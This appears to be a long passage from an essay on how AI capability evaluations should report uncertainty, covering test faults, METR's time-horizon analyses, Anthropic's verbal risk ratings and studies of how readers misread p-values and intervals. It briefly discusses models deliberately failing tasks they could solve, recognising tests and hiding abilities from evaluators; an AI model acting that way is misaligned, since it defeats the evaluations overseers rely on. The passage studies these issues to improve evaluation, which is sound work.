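Test tasks may not resemble real ones, because they need clear instructions and a reliable way to score the answers, and real projects often have neither. METR (2026) distinguishes well-defined tasks from "messy" ones in a January post on the limits of its own measurements. A model that does well only on well-defined tasks will look more dangerous than it is. But a test might also leave out the kind of help that an attacker needs most. NIST's generalized accuracy doesn't address this mismatch, because it covers only other questions of the same kind.

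Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. An attacker may have a larger computing budget, better tools or more patience than the evaluators. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic says, among the limitations listed in its August 2026 Risk Report, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and might have stronger covert capabilities.

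Contamination occurs when test material gets into a model's training data. The model may then remember answers it could not have worked out, which exaggerates its ability. In a test of refusals, contamination exaggerates safety, because a model trained on published harmful requests may refuse those and comply with others. Cotra has a related worry that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Graders also make mistakes. An automatic grader may reject a valid solution in an unexpected format or accept one that cheats.

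The table uses invented fault sizes to show how much such faults could matter for a model that solves 15 of 40 tasks, assuming a flat prior. For example, if the grader rejects one valid solution in ten, a model with a real rate of 50% will score 45% on average. To find the probability that the real rate exceeds 50%, the evaluators therefore need the probability that the rate in the test exceeds 45%.

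| Fault in the test | Rate in the test that corresponds to a real rate of 50% | Posterior probability that the real rate exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| The grader rejects one valid solution in ten | 45% | 18% |
| With better elicitation, the model would solve a quarter more tasks | 40% | 39% |
| The model deliberately fails one in five of the tasks it could solve | 40% | 39% |
| Five of the tasks were in the training data, and the model solved all five | 50% on the other 35 tasks | 0.6% |
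| Real tasks are harder, with success rates ten points lower | 60% | 0.2% |

A gain of a quarter from better elicitation is well within the range evaluators have seen, since a larger budget improved performance by up to 59% in the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. Faults can also add up, and with both the strict grader and the weak elicitation, the probability would be about 60%. By comparison, the choice between the two experts' priors moved it between 0.2% and 22%.

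### From 6% to 15%

Evaluators seldom know how large these faults are, or whether a given test has any. They can still put a probability on them. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the test understates the model's ability, and that if it does, the model is as likely as not to be over the threshold. The total probability is then

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50% = 15%

Ten of those 15 percentage points come from doubts about the test, and running more tasks of the same kind will not remove them. If the model solved 150 of 400 tasks, the statistical part would fall almost to zero, but the total would still be 10%. Suppose an independent team instead spent the money trying to raise the score on the original 40 tasks, and failed. If that reduced the chance that the test understates the model's ability from 20% to 5%, the total would be 8%.

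The result depends on two numbers that nobody can read off the test data.

| Chance that the test understates ability | Total if the chance of being over the threshold is then 25% | If it is 50% | If it is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| 20% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 40% | 14% | 24% | 34% |

The 20% should be the evaluators' probability that the test is faulty after they have seen the score, because a surprisingly low score is a reason to suspect the test. Suppose the expert who expected success rates near 60% began with a 20% probability that the test was faulty, and thought a faulty test was equally likely to produce any score. The 15 successes would raise that probability to about 25%. An expert who had expected a low score would become less suspicious of the test.

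A developer who would rather publish 7% than 15% can claim that the chance of a faulty test is only 2%. This is another slanted prior, but here a regulator can check it. Evaluators often retest models later with better tools, and a regulator could record how often the retest moved a model's score over a threshold. After a few dozen cases, a claim of 2% would be hard to defend if the record showed 20%. This won't work for models that successfully hide their abilities, since those cases would never enter the record.

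### The same gap in intervals and p-values

Frequentist reports also leave out these doubts. If a model exactly at the threshold deliberately failed one in five of the tasks it could do, its chance of solving 15 or fewer would be 44% rather than 7.7%. The Wilson interval would contain the model's real rate of 50% in only about 79% of tests, instead of the usual 96%, and readers could not tell this from the published figures.

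Frequentists can add a bound without putting a probability on the fault. The upper limit of the interval in the running example is 53%. If the model hides at most a fifth of its successes, the limit becomes 53% / 0.8, or about 66%. A report could give this limit for several sizes of fault, so that readers could see how large a fault would change the decision. The bound adds little in this example because the upper limit is above 50% even with no fault. It is more useful for a model that solved 8 of 40 tasks. The upper limit would then be about 35%, and the model would have to hide almost a third of its successes before the limit reached 50%. The minister would still have to judge whether hiding that many is plausible.

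Readers are probably more likely to miss the gap between a test score and real capability with a posterior than with an interval, mainly because of how people word it. "The success rate on these tasks is between 24% and 53%" mentions the tasks, while "There is a 6% probability that the model is over the threshold" leaves them out. The second statement also answers the minister's question so directly that the minister has little reason to ask what is missing. Evaluators could write "6% if the test is a fair measure of the model's ability", but an adviser summarising the report or a journalist writing a headline could easily drop that condition.

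### Should a benchmark report a probability at all?

One response is to avoid calling benchmark scores probabilities. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of attempts with a given outcome, such as harmful or harmless. Developers sometimes present that share as the probability of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues recommend terms such as "observed frequency" or "sample proportion", because "probability" can lead readers to generalise too far. A model that refuses 95% of the prompts in a test may refuse a different share of the prompts its users write.

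Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, about 81% test only for risks their developers had defined beforehand, and only 72 state which risks they leave out. Only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The gaps are good reasons for this caution, because no statistical method can recover information about a risk the test didn't cover.

Yu and colleagues also propose a partial fix: multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests involving hate or toxicity. In a large collection of real chats, these requests made up about 5 and 14 of every 10,000, respectively. Multiplying gives roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. The estimated exposure is about six times as high for hate as for self-harm,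 although the model was only about twice as likely to comply with a hateful request.

This weighting suits harms that come from many ordinary users. It suits a weapons threshold much less well, because one determined person may matter more than a million casual users, and past chats are little help in predicting what that person would ask. It also needs a separate measure of severity, which Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to include.

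Followers of Dennis Lindley, who wanted every kind of uncertainty expressed as a probability, would object to avoiding the word "probability". They would say that doubts about elicitation or hidden abilities need probabilities too, and that these probabilities can only be degrees of belief. They would accept "observed frequency" as a correct name for the 37.5%, but say that it doesn't answer the minister, who has to act on some opinion about the model even if the evaluators don't supply one.

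The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues admire the risk assessments of safety engineers, who treat a probability as an estimate that allows for uncertainty, changing conditions and failures that depend on one another. They object to using the word for a raw count that allows for none of these. By that standard, the 37.5% is an observed frequency, while the 15% could be called a probability of crossing the threshold, provided the evaluators explain where the 20% came from. The 6% is a proper probability, but of a narrower claim than most readers will assume.

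### How analysis choices move METR's time horizons

How large are these gaps in practice? METR has published an unusually frank answer for one of the best-known measures of AI ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long, and usually let each model try each task eight times. The standard analysis assumes that

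success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March, METR (2026) examined how far reasonable changes to this analysis would move the results. Most of the examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model tested, at 11 hours 59 minutes.

The shape of the fitted curve made a surprising difference to the estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and when METR changed its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost no failures on easy tasks, so even a few make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve also declines more slowly for long tasks, where there are few data points to correct it, so the estimated horizon gets longer. A version with the same steepness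 for every model best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of public research tasks that involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. Contamination could produce a similar difference, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

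The task lengths were also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual people's times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses, used when no one had completed the task, were within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths in such data are likely to be overestimates, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. METR roughly estimated that correcting for this would reduce those models' horizons by 30%, but it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

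Suppose a framework required action at a time horizon of 8 hours, about a working day. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Assume that each estimate below has an interval of that size containing 95% of the probability, and that the uncertainty is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The probability of exceeding the threshold then varies widely from one estimate to the next.

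| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon | Probability of a horizon above 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | 87% |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h | 63% |
| Same steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | 55% |
| Standard curve, corrected for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 45% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 38% |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 13% |

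METR points out that the estimates from reasonable alternative choices generally fall within its confidence intervals. This is partly reassuring, but the intervals are wide because METR resamples whole groups of tasks as well as single attempts, to allow for luck in which tasks the test contains. An interval that allowed only for luck in the attempts would have been far narrower and missed most of these alternative estimates.

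However, checking that results stay inside an interval is a weak test for a reader who needs to know whether a model crosses a threshold. Most of the changes METR tried lower the horizon of Opus 4.6, which suggests a bias rather than random error. A reader who computed a probability from the standard analysis would get 87%, with no hint that an equally careful analyst might get 38%. Opus 4.6 was an extreme case because it was close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Most other models' results moved less, but regulators care most about the models nearest that limit.

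Bayesian methods still have this problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents a Bayesian reanalysis in which four models of progress fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The model with steady exponential growth gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. That 95% holds only if growth is exponential, and the data are not enough to establish that. A minister who used the interval to plan for when models would reach the next threshold would be relying on an assumption that the other three models, which fit about as well, do not make.

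The horizon also depends on how human task times are measured, and METR estimates in its January post that different conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. The people who were timed were skilled professionals, but the best engineers at AI companies would be faster. METR also left out the time spent by people who failed a task, often for irrelevant reasons. Counting that time would have made the tasks look longer.

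By June the tests were too easy to give an upper limit. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not bound the model's abilities from the results. METR nevertheless judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on trends, knowledge of earlier models, some additional information from Anthropic and weaknesses it had noticed, such as poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. That is a sensible way to reach an opinion, but no formula for an interval or a posterior would produce the same judgment from the scores. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

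### Anthropic's overall judgements

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic moves from capability to risk by considering what its models can do, how they behave, how it trained them and what safeguards it has, and then rating each risk in words. In the February 2026 report, it rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from help with known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from automated research "very low". It rated help with novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

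The report's summary of its risk ratings gives no probabilities for terms such as "very low", though the report does quantify the size of the harm. For sabotage, Anthropic's example is a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Readers therefore learn roughly how bad an outcome the company has in mind, but not whether "very low" means one chance in 50 or one in 5,000. People attach quite different percentages to such words, so two readers could come away with different ideas of the risk without realizing it.

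The rating for misalignment has since changed. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the overall risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the estimate had risen while the label stayed the same. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", in a section now titled "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" instead of "Sabotage". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

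That reason favours overall judgements, because the incidents happened outside the tests and would not have changed a posterior computed from a fixed set of test tasks. But without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the incidents doubled its estimate of the risk or multiplied it by ten. The company might describe both an increase from 0.1% to 0.2% and one from 1% to 10% as a change from "very low" to "low", though they would call for very different responses.

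Verbal grades also make it hard to check how the evidence combines. The August report uses four lines of evidence to support its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It grades such misalignment "unlikely" on both experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, each taken alone, and "somewhat unlikely" on both experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each is the probability someone starting from even odds would reach on that evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, multiplying the odds gives a combined probability of about 0.6%. If they all share one weakness, the combined probability could be close to 15%. For instance, earlier models may have seemed well-behaved only because they too recognised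 the tests. Readers who see only the grades can't tell how much the four lines overlap, so they can't check whether "very unlikely" is justified.

A verbal judgement can later prove wrong for reasons that no test would have revealed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the August report revised one of Anthropic's February verdicts on weapons, after filters had been off for some conversations. Besides the 20% for "something is wrong with the test", a report therefore also needs a probability for "something is wrong with the safeguards". Records of past surprises are probably the best guide to both.

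### What METR's reviews add

Outside reviewers can check whether such a judgement follows from the evidence. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the February report's section on automated research. In the original, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". METR was criticising the argument, and the risk could still have been very low.

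The August report got a similar response on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

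The doubt about detection is the most damaging of these criticisms because it affects how strongly the rating counts as evidence. Suppose a method would give a "low" rating to 95% of companies whose risk is low and to 70% of those whose risk is higher. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that a company's risk was higher would still see a chance of about 16% after reading the rating. If the method gave that rating to only 10% of the riskier companies, the chance would fall to about 3%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, since no one has run Anthropic's method on a company known to be at high risk. Kaur's advice to try a red-team procedure on a model known to be dangerous applies here too, though it would be much harder to follow.

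Agreement that a model's risk is "low" is also less reassuring about future models if the risk is low because of limited capabilities rather than good safeguards. Good safeguards might still work for the next model, but its capabilities may no longer be limited.

Two assessors can agree about the risk from automated research but disagree about whether models have crossed a threshold. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August report sets the point of possible concern at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic thought its models had not reached that point but was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more access to the company's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk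 from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

"Plausible" could mean 20% or 60%. For a threshold meant to give early warning, even 20% might be enough to act on. If each side had given a probability with reasons, readers would have known how far apart the two sides were.

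## How non-specialists read p-values, intervals and probabilities

The proposal assumes that people read p-values and confidence intervals as probabilities, and that they would understand a posterior probability better. Psychologists have been testing the first assumption for six decades, mostly on students, researchers and doctors. They have tested the second much less, and most of those studies measured what people decided rather than what they understood.

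### Professor Bumbledorf's interval

In 2014 Rink Hoekstra and colleagues asked nearly 600 Dutch psychology students and researchers to consider a fictional Professor Bumbledorf, who runs an experiment and reports that the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.1 to 0.4. Respondents then marked six statements as true or false. One put the chance that this range contains the true mean at 95%, and another was that the "null hypothesis" of a zero mean is likely to be incorrect. The correct answer was "false" for all six, because none follows from the definition of a confidence interval.

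*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that only about 2% of respondents got all six statements right. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) later noted that researchers accepted more than three of the statements on average and did not clearly outperform students who had never had a statistics lecture. Someone answering by coin toss would accept three on average and get all six right 1.6% of the time.

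A result so close to guessing could mean that respondents didn't know what a confidence interval is, or that the questionnaire failed to measure what they knew. Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, suggested that respondents may have read the statements in a way that made them true. They might, for example, have taken "95% probability" to mean the share of all such intervals that contain their true mean. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that nothing in the data suggests respondents had this in mind, and that this reading only repeats the definition of a confidence interval without giving any information about where this particular mean lies.

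García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the survey's design may have produced the result. Respondents had to judge every statement, and all were meant to be false, so someone who tends to agree would look the same as someone who misunderstood. They repeated the survey with Spanish students and added two statements that they considered correct. Between about 50% and 80% of the first-year students accepted each of the original six. But one of the added statements assigned a 0.95 probability to Bumbledorf's interval containing the true mean, and the systematic review rejects it for the same reason as the original version, so even specialists disagree about which answers are correct.

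Open questions avoid some of these problems. In 2018 Tam and colleagues asked 247 Australian general practitioners what a p-value of 0.05 meant and had them elaborate in their own words. 29% chose the right answer. Most explanations treated the p-value either as the probability of a hypothesis or as a simple pass/fail threshold, so the doctors made these errors without a prompt from a questionnaire.

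Five of Bumbledorf's six statements are true for a reader with a flat prior. The other, that the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of repeated experiments, is wrong on any view because the true mean is fixed. The survey therefore mostly counted one mistake, treating a confidence interval as a posterior, which often does little harm.

### Reading "not significant" as "no effect"

A more harmful mistake is to take a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Confidence intervals seem to make this mistake less common. In research by Fiona Fidler, 39% of the Australian students read non-significant results as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw an interval.

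The benefit of intervals depends on readers not treating them as significance tests. Coulson and colleagues asked 330 published researchers about two studies with similar results. Among those who saw intervals, about 95% of those who interpreted them without mentioning significance correctly called the results similar, compared with 40% of those who mentioned it. Many doctors also treat intervals as tests. Agarwal and colleagues, in *Crossing the null does not mean "no effect"*, surveyed internal medicine physicians and found that fewer than 20% recognised a non-zero effect when the interval included zero effect. A minister who sees an interval of 24% to 53% and notices only that it includes 50% is making the same mistake.

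### Do readers understand posteriors better?

Suzuki (2021), in *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking?*, asked 517 people in Ireland to imagine they were policymakers deciding whether to introduce a new bus line. The line would add 1% to public transport spending and could reduce traffic jams by 1% to 15%. Each participant read one of four descriptions of the uncertainty before deciding. Suzuki chose the numbers so that the two descriptions in each row of the table match mathematically.

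| Uncertainty | Described with a significance test | Would introduce the line | Described with a probability | Would introduce the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Statistically significant, p-value of 2% | 82% | Estimate correct with a probability of 95% | 91% |
| Higher | Not statistically significant, p-value of 25% | 39% | Estimate correct with a probability of 68% | 83% |

Suzuki concludes, perhaps rightly, that probabilities help people see uncertainty as a matter of degree. In the higher-uncertainty case, the bus line still has about an 87% chance of reducing traffic by any amount, so the 83% who approved it were not being reckless. Many of those who rejected it had probably taken "not significant" to mean "doesn't work".

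The same figures also fit a less favorable explanation, that people who saw a probability barely reacted to it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop from 91% to 83% is about −1 to 15 percentage points. Suzuki had expected only 38% to approve at a probability of 68%, and attributes the higher approval rate to a greater willingness to take risks. The experiment had no correct answer, so it can't show which explanation is better.

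The comparison also put p-values at a slight disadvantage, because the people who saw one also read the label "significant" or "not significant" and an explanation of the 5% convention. Suzuki suspects that readers may learn the mistake from this explanation. In earlier experiments by Blakeley McShane and David Gal, students without statistical training saw p-values with no explanation and ignored the 5% threshold. McShane and Gal also found that printing the posterior probability beside the p-value reduced all-or-nothing readings. Evaluators could easily print both.

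*Speaking on Data's Behalf* (Chandler, Martinez and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with 933 American adults, who read evaluations of new classroom technologies described in either frequentist or Bayesian terms. The posterior probabilities ranged from 52.9% to 99.8%. At every level of uncertainty, people who read the Bayesian version were more likely to recommend the new technology, especially when the p-value was above 0.05. Those who recommended it were also surer of their choice, and participants found the Bayesian version easier to understand.

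People can find a format easy to read without understanding it. Chandler, Finucane and colleagues (2017) argue in *Speaking on the data's behalf*, an earlier account of the work, that the extra confidence suggests a different reading of the evidence rather than a lower standard of proof. They warn that the choice of format "is not neutral", but leave open which format is better.

*Is the glass half empty or half full?*, a dissertation experiment with 30 US congressional aides and 36 politics students, is probably the closest anyone has come to testing ministers' advisers. Participants rated education programmes of differing cost and difficulty. The aides reacted more favourably to the Bayesian version on all six questions, which covered how clear and informative the evidence was and whether it justified an endorsement. Among the students, the difference was significant on three questions.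 The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were so few aides, but its direction matches the larger experiments.

In all these studies, readers were deciding whether to adopt something, and the probability described its benefit. If the pattern carries over, a minister who reads "94% probability that the model is below the threshold" will approve a release more readily than one who reads "not significant, p = 0.077". If the evaluators instead tested the null hypothesis that a model is safe and found weak evidence against it, probability wording might make the minister more willing to order safeguards. The same change of format could therefore favour either release or safeguards, depending on which claim the probability describes.

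The choice of claim can also mislead someone who understands probabilities well. In *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial of a drug added to chemotherapy for bowel cancer. The probability that the combination was better than chemotherapy alone was 98%, but the probability that it reduced the death rate by at least 20%, their example of a worthwhile benefit, was 8%. They also warn that a patient told of a 97% probability that a drug works better on average may think it has a 97% chance of helping them personally. Similarly, a minister could mistake a 6% probability that a model is over the threshold for a 6% success rate, when the model succeeded in 37.5% of attempts.

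Efthimiou and colleagues favour probability statements but did not test them on readers, and they suggest a randomised trial with clinicians and patients. A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco addresses part of this question by giving about 100 clinicians updated probabilities of disease, with or without a 95% interval. Michalopoulos and Zhu (2026), who support Bayesian methods, wrote their guide, *Why Bayesian Statistics Might Be the Right Approach for Making Policy*, partly because policymakers may not know how to interpret a Bayesian result.

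Bayes factors are easier to misread than posteriors because readers can mistake the factor for the posterior odds, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Researchers make this mistake too. Jorge Tendeiro and colleagues reviewed 167 psychology articles that used Bayes factors and reported in 2024 that researchers had carried misconceptions over from p-values.

### The "chance to beat the control"

Internet companies have been showing probabilities to managers for years. To test a change to a website, a company shows some visitors the current page (the control) and others the changed page. Some software displays the new page's "chance to beat the control". In 2022 Ron Kohavi, Alex Deng and Lukas Vermeer, who had run such experiments at large technology companies, listed this display among the field's common errors because the figure is often 100% minus the p-value. A p-value of 0.05 is then shown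 as a 95% chance of beating the control.

Most tested ideas fail. Kohavi and colleagues collected figures showing that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft succeeded, and about 8% of those tested on Airbnb's search. If a company tested each idea with 80% power and declared a win whenever the new page was significantly better in a two-sided test at the 5% level, about 6% of its wins would be false at Microsoft's success rate, and about 26% at Airbnb's.

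A manager who understands "95% chance" as intended is still misled, because the number doesn't account for how rarely such ideas work. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior would have the same problem. An AI developer that tries dozens of small changes to a safeguard is in a similar position to Airbnb, and should expect many of its apparent improvements to disappear.

### What "unlikely" means to readers

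Some evaluators use words instead of numbers, as Anthropic does when it rates a risk "low" or "very low". But people can use the same phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

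One remedy is to define the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US intelligence community both have official scales for this, but the scales differ.

| Probability | Climate panel's term | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Very unlikely (0–10%) | Almost no chance (1–5%) |
| 15% | Unlikely (0–33%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) |
| 40% | About as likely as not (33–66%) | Unlikely (20–45%) |

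An official who had moved from one field to the other could easily misjudge a report that used these words without numbers. Most readers don't know either scale, and giving them one isn't enough. David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from the climate panel's reports and state the probability that each conveyed. Even people who could consult the panel's definitions gave numbers much closer to 50% than the panel intended, for both "very likely" and "very unlikely". When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word, people's answers moved closer to the official meaning and differed more clearly between terms. In a 2014 study, Budescu's team found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages.

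Readers of a model evaluation may find "very unlikely" more alarming than its writers intended, which is a good reason to print the number in the sentence itself rather than in a glossary. Keeping the word as well would suit more readers. Of 80 people surveyed for *Medicine in words and numbers*, 34 preferred a numerical scale, 20 a verbal one and 26 a combination.

### Six in a hundred

Psychologists who study risk often recommend expressing probabilities as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. In a standard problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, a mammogram detects 90% of cancers, 9% of healthy women get a false alarm, and the task is to find how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, along with about 89 of the 990 without it. So 9 of the 98 women with a positive result have cancer, or about one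 in eleven. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists answered correctly when given the percentages, but 87% did after training in how to turn them into counts.

Some of the improvement may come from the training itself, but the evidence isn't limited to one group of doctors. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, cites five studies in which health professionals were more accurate with natural frequencies than with probabilities.

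Writing "6 in 100" instead of "6%" is a much smaller change, because the reader still has to do all the arithmetic. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports no significant difference in comprehension between percentages and frequencies in a trial with 245 people. When the figure describes a single AI model, it is also unclear what the 100 things are.

Evaluators could answer that by spelling out the whole calculation. If 10,000 models had true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each attempted the 40 tasks, about 244 would solve exactly 15, and about 14 of those 244 would have a true rate above 50%. This takes longer to read than "6%", but it makes the flat prior visible, so an expert who thinks real models are nothing like those 10,000 can object to it.

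### Trust, and the missing study of officials

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as some officials fear. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a numerical range around a figure such as the unemployment rate reduced trust in the figure only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. If that holds for AI, printing an interval should reduce trust in an evaluation only slightly, and less than writing "subject to considerable uncertainty" would.

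No published experiment appears to have tested how officials read AI evaluation results. The closest is *RiskRAG* (2025), which tested a system that writes risk reports for AI models. Developers, designers and media professionals chose a model, read a report and then reconsidered their choice. The developers and media professionals were less confident in their decisions afterwards, and comments suggest that concrete examples of harm had made people more cautious, which is arguably what a risk report should do. But the reports described harms rather than statistical uncertainty, and none of the groups consisted of officials.

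Organisations that publish evaluations know that readers may struggle to understand them. The risk register in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, notes that users may not understand how it displays scores, and prescribes tests with the intended audience. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) offers three levels of detail, starting with a plain-language label modelled on food labels. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to explain what a score means and which sources of uncertainty they left out.

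Until someone tests officials directly, the best evidence comes from other fields, though it is a better guide to some questions than to others. Students, doctors and published researchers all tend to treat a cut-off as a verdict, so ministers probably do as well. The size of the shift towards approval is much less certain, because a mistake about a bus line or a classroom tool has minor consequences. A government could find out fairly cheaply by showing several hundred of its own staff the result of 15 in 40 in one of the three formats, assigned at random, and asking each how likely the model is to be over the threshold and what they would do about it.

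### When the misreading is harmless

If readers will treat a confidence interval as a Bayesian posterior interval regardless of any explanation in the report, the harm depends on how much the two intervals differ. *Optimal error intervals for properties of the quantum state* (2016) quotes the physicist Edwin Jaynes's view that confidence intervals are satisfactory only where they happen to agree with Bayesian ones. *P values, confidence intervals, or confidence levels for hypotheses?* (2009) notes that, in a standard example, the two agree if the prior is flat.

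Evaluators can check this by calculating how much posterior probability lies inside a published 95% confidence interval. In the table's second example, the tested model gave one harmful answer in 300 requests, and the previous model gave none in 10,000.

| Result and 95% Wilson interval | Prior | Posterior probability that the true rate is in the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 successes in 40 tasks, 24% to 53% | Flat | 95% |
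| | Expert who expected about 60% | 89% |
| | Expert who expected about 20% | 90% |
| 1 harmful answer in 300, 0.06% to 1.9% | Flat | 96% |
| | Flat, plus the previous model's record at a tenth of its weight | 82% |
| | Flat, plus the previous model's record at full weight | 2% |

For 15 successes in 40 tasks, reading the 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true success rate is close to harmless. The two experts disagreed sharply before the test, yet either would be only slightly overconfident in reading it this way. With several hundred tasks, the overconfidence would nearly disappear. The probability that the true rate exceeds 50% depends more on prior beliefs, and the same two experts put it at 22% and 0.2%. The interval is therefore adequate for judging roughly how capable the model is, but it may mislead a reader who uses it to judge the risk that the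 model exceeds a threshold near the end of the interval.

For rare harms, the misreading can be badly wrong even with 300 requests, because one harmful answer provides little information compared with the old model's long clean record. A reader who fully trusts that record should think the true rate is almost certainly below the whole interval. If they suspect that the new model differs from the old one, they should give the record less weight and estimate a rate closer to the interval.

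Reading a 95% interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true effect is also risky when "no effect" is a real possibility, as with a minor change to a safeguard. By Berger and Sellke's calculation, if there was an even chance beforehand that the change did nothing, an interval that only just excludes zero has at most about a 70% probability of containing the true effect. The same misreading is risky for intervals selected because of where they fall, such as those of the models a regulator has cleared, which are the ones a minister is most likely to see.

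## What the decision needs from the report

The proposal's first premise is that people deciding about a model need the probability that it has crossed the threshold, but that depends on how they decide. A minister who weighs the harm from two possible mistakes needs a probability, while a regulator who follows a rule fixed beforehand only needs to know whether the result passes.

### The cost-based cut-off

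The minister can release an unsafe model or needlessly delay a safe one. Let the cost of a needless delay be 1 and the cost of releasing an unsafe model be L. If p is the posterior probability that the model is unsafe, the expected cost of releasing it is p × L, and the expected cost of delaying it is 1 − p. Releasing costs no more than delaying when p × L ≤ 1 − p, which rearranges to

p ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

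If L is 10, the cut-off is 9%, and the model that solved 15 of 40 tasks passes because its probability is 5.9%. If L is 100, the cut-off is 1% and the model fails. The decision changes when L is about 16, so a minister who can't give an exact value for L only has to judge whether an unsafe release would be more or less than 16 times as bad as a needless delay.

L also depends on how often an unsafe model would cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the damage would be $200 billion and a needless delay would cost $1 billion. If every model over the threshold caused that damage, L would be 200 and the cut-off 0.5%. If only one in twenty did, L would be 10 and the cut-off 9%. A capability test provides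 almost no information about which rate is closer to the truth.

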